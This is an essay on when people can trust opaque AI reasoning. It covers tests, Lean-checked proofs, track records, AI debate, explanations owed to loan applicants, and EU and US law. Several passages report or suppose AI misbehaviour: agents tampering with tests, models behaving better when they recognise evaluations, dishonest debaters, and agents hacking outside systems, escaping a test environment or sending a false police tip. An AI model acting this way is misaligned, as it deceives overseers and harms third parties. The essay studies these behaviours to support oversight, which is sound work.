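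The best reply to these worries is that people do not have to read everything. A test runs the program and compares the result with the correct one, which works equally well on readable and opaque code. Suppose a set of tests takes a person five minutes to run and assess, and catches 80% of errors. With the other numbers from the earlier example, the expected total time is 13.4 minutes for the smaller loss, less than for any other approach in the table. For the larger loss it is 67.4 minutes, which is less than for reading opaque work but more than for reading readable work or doing the task by hand. If someone can state exactly what the program should do, computer-checked proofs can give much stronger assurance than tests.

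AI reviewers can also take over some of the reading. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. But 89% said they checked whether AI comments on pull requests they reviewed were valid, so part of the work has shifted from reading code to checking the AI's comments.

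A second automated check adds protection only if it catches errors the first one misses. If tests and an AI reviewer each miss 20% of errors, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. With the larger loss, users then lose an average of 12 minutes per task to missed errors. If both miss the same 20%, perhaps because one model wrote the code, the tests and the review and misunderstood the request each time, the average loss is still 60 minutes.

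## Trusting a result without following the reasoning

If a test can replace reading the code, people may be able to do without explanations in other work too. The argument for this has two premises:

1. It is reasonable to trust a source that is reliable.
2. People can establish that a source is reliable without understanding how it works.

If both are true, people can reasonably trust the results of opaque reasoning once they have established that the source is reliable. Most people already trust pocket calculators this way.

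### Relying on what you do not understand

The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of trust between people in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. He argued that if you have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reason to believe the claim, even if you could never follow the expert's reasons. Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

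Mathematicians also depend on one another. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that he gave up on fully understanding some famous results in his field, and that sometimes you have to trust the authors and others who have, hopefully, read the paper.

In these cases, somebody understands each part of the work, but perhaps nobody does when a model reaches a result by opaque reasoning. Hardwig argued in a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, that relying on experts means relying on their honesty as well as their competence. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) applies a similar distinction to machines, using research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Performance trust concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Wood's example is a weapons system that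 reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but does not account for nearby civilians.

So it matters what a source is reliable at. A person needs only performance trust to accept the answer to a sum. But a coding agent that tampers with its tests may have an excellent record of passing them, and that record would be a poor reason to give it access to a company's systems.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended the other premise in *Grounds for Trust*, a 2018 paper about computer simulations. A simulation can involve far more steps than anyone can follow. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists are still justified in believing its results if a reliable process produced them. To judge reliability, they suggest checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations. Scientists can also test whether the results hold after small changes to the set-up, look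 at the record of similar simulations, and draw on the expert knowledge that went into the model.

Some of this evidence is missing for a language model. People can check the simulation's program against the equations they wrote, but nobody wrote down the method a language model uses. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are too large or technical for their users to understand from systems that nobody is in a position to understand even in principle, and it puts large language models in both groups. The evidence that a model is reliable therefore has to come mostly from its results.

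Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that in medicine, explaining how a system produces its results can matter less than showing by experiment that the results are accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood.

A plausible explanation can also be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. Sixty-three of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

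But sometimes understanding a system reveals a danger that its track record doesn't show. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes such a case, in which models predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model made of readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the hospital records because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, and they then decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same thing.

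More tests on the same kind of records would have confirmed the rule. A trial in which the model's predictions determined patients' care could have shown that the rule was wrong, but would have harmed patients in the process. The argument for trusting opaque reasoning therefore holds when the evidence of reliability applies to the intended use. People can gather this evidence by checking each result, counting past successes, or having AI systems challenge each other.

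### Checking each result

Finding an answer can be far harder than checking it. Consider a puzzle with 300 on/off switches and 1,000 rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but checking a proposed setting means looking at no more than 3,000 switch positions. The check is the same no matter who proposed the setting or how they found it.

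Some answers are harder to check. A claim that no setting works, for example, can't be confirmed by inspecting a single setting. Aaronson's *Updates!* describes a quantum computing experiment in which a Chinese team reported sampling from a system of 3,050 photons. The time an ordinary computer needs to verify such outputs directly grows exponentially with the size of the experiment.

The switch puzzle is a version of 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that there is some constant *c* above zero such that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* switches. Many other results about the difficulty of problems assumed that it was true. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow,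 gives the running time of the new algorithm, which apart from a much smaller factor is

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The exponent is *n* multiplied by a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for any positive *c*, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps on large enough puzzles.

Nobody could have confirmed this by running the algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules). No computer could store a puzzle that large. On any puzzle anyone could test, the algorithm would look no better than exhaustive search, so the evidence had to come from a proof.

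OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with exact rules. Whoever writes a Lean proof, whether a person or an AI, states both the theorem and the argument in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by Lean's rules. The check does not depend on the author's reliability, and the proof need not resemble the reasoning the author used to find it.

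The outside check mattered because the original argument was hard to read. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the review, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to the journalist Xu Yue in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026), Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the reviewers produced a clearer one before the proof was released. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and Anthropic had released its own.

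Henry Yuen accepted a result on similar grounds. In 2016, he proved part of a conjecture about repeated quantum games, and OpenAI's AI later proved the stronger version he had left open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct, citing its Lean version, but says he will need time to digest it. Without a formal proof, experts have to check more of the argument themselves. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, which covers ten research-level problems, acknowledges that the correctness of its attempts was hard to establish without expert review.

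### What a proof checker does not check

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) therefore recommends that people check the statement's assumptions and conclusion themselves. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. The statement is true, but only because there are no even primes greater than 2. Proofs about software have the same weakness. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

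Small changes in wording can also turn one theorem into another. "Every lock has a key that opens it" is very different from "there is a key that opens every lock". *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested ways to detect such changes on 2,183 statements paired with formal versions. Checking only that the formal version was well formed caught 41.2% of the altered versions, and a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. The paper's own method, which examines what a statement implies and what would imply it, caught 89.6%, with false alarms on 3.0% of the faithful versions.

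About one altered statement in ten would still go undetected, so an expert should read any important statement. This is usually manageable because a theorem tends to be much shorter than its proof. Szeider checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's refutation and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's. The Lean proof is therefore enough to refute the hypothesis, but the claim about the algorithm's exact speed depends on the written argument.

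A Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which Lean accepted even though the written proof was still wrong.

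Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's AI proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning they can give a fluid infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification all but guaranteed the proof was correct. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean establishes the theorem, but one estimate in the written paper requires control of four additional derivatives (rates of change), whereas the closest Lean version requires five. They do not claim that the written estimate is wrong, but a mathematician who used it in other work would be relying on something Lean had not checked.

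People who rely on Lean to check a written proof also have to check the proof's translation into Lean. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts compared students' proofs with the Lean code that an AI system produced from them. They judged separately whether the system had preserved what the student wrote and whether it had correctly assessed each step. *FaithSieve* (2026) argues that a formal version can be used to evaluate a written proof only if it matches each local inference as well as the meaning of each claim.

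Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The journalist Liu Jia reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) that the medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems, but see solving them as a tool and proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding. When people solve a famous problem, they usually find new methods, which others simplify over the years until students can learn them. The medallists fear that a race to produce true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

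Even a person can check a proof without understanding it. As a graduate student, Fortnow spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step, but he had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. Conversely, a failed attempt at a proof can teach a lot. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11 but noticing that repeatedly taking the differences between successive *n*th powers eventually gives a constant, *n*!. For the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64, the differences are 7, 19 and 37, then 12 and 18, and finally 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1.

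In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects interpreting an AI's proof may likewise take many mathematicians.

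Neither side's argument is a reason to doubt a correctly stated theorem that Lean has checked. Someone who only needs to know whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true can rely on the Lean proof, but adapting the algorithm to another problem requires knowing why it works. That explanation can come later. The refutation's reviewers plan to produce a fully human-readable proof and hold meetings about it into 2027.

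AI can also help make papers easier to read. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) says that most of the papers OpenAI had released earlier that month were hard to read even for experts, but that Claude produced a better-written version of one when Fortnow asked. That version also needs checking, since Lean checked at most the original theorem.

### Counting past successes

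When nobody can check each answer cheaply, people can test the system on many cases with known answers and use its record to judge new ones. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this probability to 5%:

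(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* cases without a failure is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 such cases, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. A system that fails more often than 1 in 10,000 would pass that test less than 5% of the time. If one failure occurs, the same bound requires about 47,000 cases.

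Tests this large are feasible when a computer can grade the results. But if an expert needs ten minutes to check each result, checking 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Even if the failure rate is shown to be at most 1 in 10,000, a system that handles a million tasks a day could still fail up to 100 times a day.

The calculation assumes the cases are independent. Suppose the testers write 100 problems and make 300 slightly different versions of each. If the system gets every version of a problem right or every version wrong, the testers have only 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3%.

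It also assumes that the system will face the same mix of cases in use as in testing. Suppose it fails half the time on a kind of case that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the test cases and never fails on anything else. It has an 86% chance of getting through 30,000 test cases without a failure. If that kind of case later makes up 1 in 100 real cases, the system will fail on 0.5% of all real cases, 50 times the bound. The record on asthma and pneumonia was misleading in a similar way, because acting on the prediction would have changed the treatment that made it true.

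Knowing how a system works can help people foresee such a change. Wood and Rebera point out that users of an opaque system may not know what would cause it to make mistakes, and so may be unable to set suitable limits on its use. They argue that people can still use such systems responsibly if they have good practical judgement and at least minimal knowledge of how the system works. In one of their examples, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human prevents harm by checking the video and seeing no weapon. This works because the human can check the result. If the same system controlled a weapon that fired on its own, there might be no time to check.

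Very rare disasters are also hard to rule out by counting failures in tests. To show that a system causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about 3 billion hours without one, or roughly 340,000 years. Running thousands of copies of an AI model at once in simulation would shorten the wait, but the simulation would have to include whatever causes the disaster in reality. Engineers of safety-critical systems usually also rely on knowing how parts fail and on backups that fail for different reasons. People know much less about how an opaque model fails.

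A further problem, which hardly arises with drugs or bridges, is that a model may recognise a test and behave better in it. If it recognises a share *q* of the test cases and always behaves well in those, only the remaining cases are evidence about how it behaves in real use, so the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *q*))

If a model recognised 90% of 30,000 cases as tests, the bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognised all of them, no number of tests would help. Testers do not know *q*, because a model can recognise a test without writing so in its chain of thought. Apollo Research drew no firm conclusion from GPT-6 Astra's low rate of misbehaviour because of such test awareness. A track record was supposed to remove the need for insight into a model's reasoning, but testers need some of that insight to interpret the record.

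A track record also applies to a particular version of a model. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone can fully review it. A drug that stays the same can build up a safety record over decades, but results for one version of a model are only indirect evidence about the next.

### Having AI systems debate

A person who cannot check an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using this for oversight. Two AI systems give competing answers to a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. Training rewards the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to expose.

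Suppose a judge must decide the sum of a million numbers but has no time to add them up. One debater gives a false total. The other asks for the totals of the first and second halves of the list. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be wrong, and the honest debater points to it. The debaters then divide that half the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

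In theory, debate can settle much harder questions than checking one written proof can. A judge with limited time can verify a proposed answer to the switch puzzle without any debate. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can decide any question in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger than the class of questions whose answers the judge can verify alone. PSPACE includes the question of who will win certain board games from a given position. Without debate, the judge would have to consider every reply to every move.

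Early experiments with debate were encouraging. In the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read, while debaters who could read them argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story, and many arguments cannot be supported so simply.

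Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more serious difficulty in 2020, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives an argument with, say, 100 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If the debate can examine only one step and the honest debater has to guess, the chance of picking the false one is 1%. The dishonest debater does not need to know where the flaw is either.

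In the example of the million numbers, the honest debater could always find the false subtotal by adding. Suppose instead that the dishonest debater claims that a very large number has no factors other than 1 and itself, and supports this by claiming that each of many ranges contains none. Quick tests can show that such a number has other factors without finding any. The honest debater would then know that one of the claims was false, but might have no practical way to tell which.

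In that case, it could show the judge the test instead. But if a model detects a wrong answer through reasoning it cannot put into words, it has nothing to show. The judge also cannot simply reject every long argument that nobody can fully check, because some of them are correct.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, who later worked on measuring opaque serial depth, proposed a solution with Irving and Georgios Piliouras in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper. Their protocol gives the two systems different jobs:

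1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that support it.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover chooses one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that smaller claim, until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to check.

In the argument with 100 steps, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being true, so it no longer has to find the flaw. If the prover doesn't know which step is false either, it can't reliably pick an estimate and predict whether it is too high or too low. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only about 37%, so the argument no longer gives the judge good reason to accept the conclusion.

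The same estimates would also make a correct 100-step argument fail. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only when its claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the estimated probabilities. An argument can be stable if several independent pieces of evidence support its conclusion, but a long chain in which every step has to hold may not be. Mathematical proofs are often such chains, but people can use Lean to check them.

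The guarantee assumes that a dishonest prover does not have far more computing power than the estimator, and that the judge is right about the simple claims at the end. It describes what the best strategies would achieve, but does not show that training would find them. As with training a prover against a weaker verifier, the method could fail if both sides learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

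### Work without a cheap check

Some important work is hard to check by any of these methods. Suppose an AI safety team has to choose between two research proposals. No proof could show which is better. The results may take years, and even then the team would not know what the rejected project would have found, so a track record would build up slowly and with gaps. A debate might bring out useful considerations, but someone would still have to judge which project was more promising.

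*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could make such judgements by comparing their choices between 92 pairs of AI safety proposals with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels, or about 60%, roughly 4% of the time. Because this was the best result among several models, it is only weak evidence of any skill.

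Newer models showed no improvement when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, though with so few pairs, that score does not necessarily mean Astra has bad judgement. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted within weeks of this test, so AI's success at problems with checkable answers is poor evidence that it can be trusted to choose research.

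The test is limited because its labels are experts' opinions rather than research outcomes. If humans agree with the labels only about 77% of the time, some pairs probably have no clear answer. A model could be right when it disagrees with the experts, but nobody can currently tell this from its score. It would have to persuade the experts with reasons they could follow and check.

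## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

A strong track record can justify a bank in relying on an opaque model to decide who gets a loan. But the people the bank refuses did not choose the model, and they may want to know why, challenge the decision and have any mistake corrected. Even an accurate decision can leave them unable to do any of this.

Suppose a bank's highly accurate model refuses Ana's application for a €10,000 loan and writes her a letter saying that her debts are too high for her income. The letter is clear and plausible but unfaithful. The deciding factor was her postcode, because many borrowers in her area had stopped repaying after a factory closed. The model would still have refused her if her debts had been half as large.

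Suppose the refusal was also right, and Ana would have failed to repay. Nobody at the bank could confirm this, because a bank only learns whether someone repays if it lends to them. It therefore has much better evidence about its approvals than about its refusals. Even an excellent record would not show whether the model was right about Ana. If the model refuses 1,000 people and 950 of them would have failed to repay, the other 50 receive letters worded just as confidently and cannot tell that they are the exceptions.

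### The accountability argument

The argument that the bank has wronged Ana runs as follows:

1. People should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them.
2. To contest a decision, they need to know its real grounds.
3. Opaque systems cannot supply their real grounds.
4. Using an opaque system for such a decision therefore wrongs the person affected, even when the outcome is right.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on the kind of challenge. Ana could ask a bank employee to review her application from scratch, and the employee would not need to know the model's reasons. But Ana would not know what evidence to send. The letter would lead her to send proof about her debts, when a contract with an employer outside the area might help her more.

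Without knowing the real grounds, Ana may also be unable to discover some mistakes. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski's point that people must be able to see errors to use a right to correct them, and see which factors counted to use a right against discrimination. If most people in Ana's area belong to an ethnic minority, relying on her postcode could be unlawful discrimination, and a letter about her debts would hide it.

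The third premise is too strong. The bank can check the letter without access to the model's internal computation by running the model again on altered copies of Ana's application, much as researchers add and remove hints to test faithfulness. If the answer is still no when her debts are halved, but becomes yes when her postcode is changed to one across the city, the bank has learned that the letter is false and that her postcode mattered instead.

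Varying the facts to test a decision works best when an application consists of a few separate facts. Some factors matter only in combination, and 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations. When a language model reads 40 pages of bank statements, the bank has far more to vary, and the model may answer differently when it reads the same pages twice. The premise is easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that nobody can rely on an opaque model's own account of its reasons.

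Even if Ana would not have got the loan anyway, she may spend a year paying off debts because of the letter, apply again and receive another refusal. She has also lost the chance to find out whether the decision was lawful. These harms come from the false reason and the lack of any remedy. The bank could have treated her much better while using the same opaque system if it had tested the model and told her about the postcode.

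*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) gives a different reason to explain accurate decisions. Abiri is concerned with legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning whether people subject to a power believe it is being used rightfully. Research on procedural justice has found that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities give reasons they can understand; without such reasons, even accurate decisions look arbitrary.

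However, legitimacy in this sense does not require a faithful explanation. Ana might accept the bank's decision because the false letter sounds reasonable. Abiri also calls for impartial review and effective redress, which could expose some false reasons. But the accountability argument is a more direct objection to the letter, because Ana needs the real grounds whether or not she is content without them.

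### The double-standard objection

Human decision-makers are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. People expect a judge or an official to explain a decision in terms of beliefs and goals, not neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think automated decisions should be explained in a similar way, and that explanations of a system's inner workings would often be less useful.

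A loan officer might well have treated Ana no better. The officer could have refused the loan because of a poor impression of her area and sincerely blamed her debts. The women in Nisbett and Bellows's job-application study made similar mistakes about what had influenced their ratings.

The objection works against a demand for the model's complete internal computation, which would not help Ana anyway, but it does not excuse the letter. A loan officer who gave a false reason would also have left her unable to contest the real one, and a bank that knew its officers did this regularly would be expected to stop them. Loan officers and models can be held to the same modest standard, that the reasons given should be the ones that made the difference.

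There are also reasons to treat decisions by loan officers and models differently. Loan officers have different prejudices, so an applicant whom one refuses unfairly may succeed with another. A model can apply the same hidden factor to a million applications, and if several banks use it, an applicant may get the same answer from all of them. People also seem to have some insight into their own choices, as Morris and colleagues found in their study of home rentals, but nobody has shown that models can observe the steps behind their answers.

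However, a model is much easier to test than a loan officer. The bank can give it 1,000 versions of Ana's application in an afternoon, and it keeps no memory of the earlier ones. A loan officer would soon notice the repetition. This could justify asking more of the bank when it uses a model, because the bank can easily run a check that would be impossible with a person.

### Principles, appeals and second reviews

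Abiri accepts that explaining every output may not be feasible and suggests three substitutes: stable, published principles about what a system tries to do and will not do, short letters that explain important decisions in plain language, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed.

Published principles would help regulators and journalists more than Ana. If the bank promises not to use postcodes, an outsider can test many applications to see whether the model uses them. Ana sees only her own decision and cannot tell whether her postcode affected it. The letters are a weaker substitute, because an unfaithful letter has already misled her. The bank would have to check each letter's stated reason against the model's behaviour before sending it.

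A second review can correct a wrong decision even when nobody understands why the model made it. But if reviews happen only on appeal, they depend on people realising they have something to appeal. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 refused applicants ask for a review, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong refusals they see. Of the 50 people the model wrongly refused, about five would appeal and four would get their loans. Reviewing every refusal would help about 40, but would take 1,000 reviews instead of 100.

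The reviewer should also form a view before reading the model's reasons. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, seeing an AI's reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, even when they had relevant information that it lacked. A reviewer who reads the letter about Ana's debts first may just agree with it.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over how organisations use their personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case similar to Ana's, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does.

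A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false.

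On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to reach the result. If the agency had used a different calculation for the phone company, it had to explain that one. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could find this out for Ana by running her application with another postcode.

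The GDPR therefore requires reasons that are both real and intelligible, but Ana may still be unable to check them. An expert in the Austrian case proposed giving the customer a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could verify the agency's account. The Court did not give her a general right to such a list. An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot make it a general rule that trade secrets are withheld.

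Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the person affected considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

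Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. If the model refuses Ana on its own, she would use the GDPR. Article 86 might help if an employee made the decision after reading the model's recommendation. Some of those cases also fall under the GDPR, because the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect.

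Article 86 clearly requires intelligible reasons but is less explicit that they must be the real reasons for the decision. BEUC argues that the Court's interpretation of the GDPR should also apply here, because both rights exist so that people can challenge decisions. That is a reasonable reading, since a false account would hardly describe a decision's "main elements". But BEUC campaigns for consumers, and it wants official guidelines to confirm this reading.

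Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not help Ana yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from the European Parliament and Council, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself. The amended Act also exempts systems that were on the market before those rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every loan model now in use, so Ana might be unable to rely on Article 86 even after December 2027, unless the design of the bank's model changes significantly after that date. A court could interpret the exemption more narrowly.

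In the United States, lenders must send an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must either give the specific principal reasons or explain that the applicant can request them. A lender cannot just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that the complexity of a lender's algorithm does not excuse a failure to do this.

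The American rules put less weight on whether the applicant can understand the reasons. In the commentary's example, a lender that refuses credit because of a car's age must disclose that reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. In the US, Ana would be entitled to learn that her postcode was a principal reason, but the lender would not have to tell her that the factory closure had made it one.

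| Rule | Decisions covered | Must the reasons be the real ones? | Must they be intelligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, where no other EU law gives the right | Probably, but the wording is less explicit | Yes |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, with or without AI | Yes | Partly: they must be specific, but need not explain why a factor counted |

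A bank that copies a model's explanation into its letters to loan applicants without testing it risks breaking the law in both the United States and Europe. This is true even if the model is usually right about who will repay and the letters are easy to read.

### Responsibility for what agents do

Ana at least knows that the bank refused her loan. When an AI agent causes harm while working on its own, it may be much less clear who is at fault. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that AI systems must remain open to scrutiny as they become more capable. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they cite incidents in which OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test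 environment and hacked several companies.

Blame often depends on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish when an agent's reasoning is unreadable. Suppose the bank asks an agent to verify Ana's income, and the agent breaks into her former employer's payroll system. It may have misread a vague instruction as permission, in which case the bank should have been clearer. A bank employee may have told it to get the figures by any means. Or it may have understood that it had no permission and gone ahead anyway, which would raise questions about how its developer trained and tested it. The record of its actions could look the same in all three cases.

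Readable reasoning can help distinguish these possibilities, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, but it is not conclusive because it can leave out what influenced the agent.

Victims could still be compensated despite this difficulty. The law could make the bank pay for damage its agents cause, much as employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work. Ana's former employer would then not need to prove anything about the agent's reasoning. But the bank and the developer would still have to settle which of them should pay, and neither could be confident of preventing another break-in without knowing why the first one happened.

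### What developers have to report

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, addresses the problem before anyone is harmed. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, on each model powerful enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risks. In the report, the developer describes the model, its own assessment of the risks and the safeguards in place, and explains why it considers the risks acceptable.

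The code also calls for information relevant to how well safeguards work, such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that this turns a request from the 2025 position paper on monitorability, which Pachocki co-wrote, into a filing to the AI Office.

Legibility is not quite what that paper asked developers to report, however. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour, which can happen even if every sentence remains easy to read. The code's general wording is broad enough to cover such a decline, but it sets no monitorability test or minimum score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses a broader definition, which is how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.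 It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. A developer using this definition would have to report what its monitors can still detect as well as whether the text is readable.

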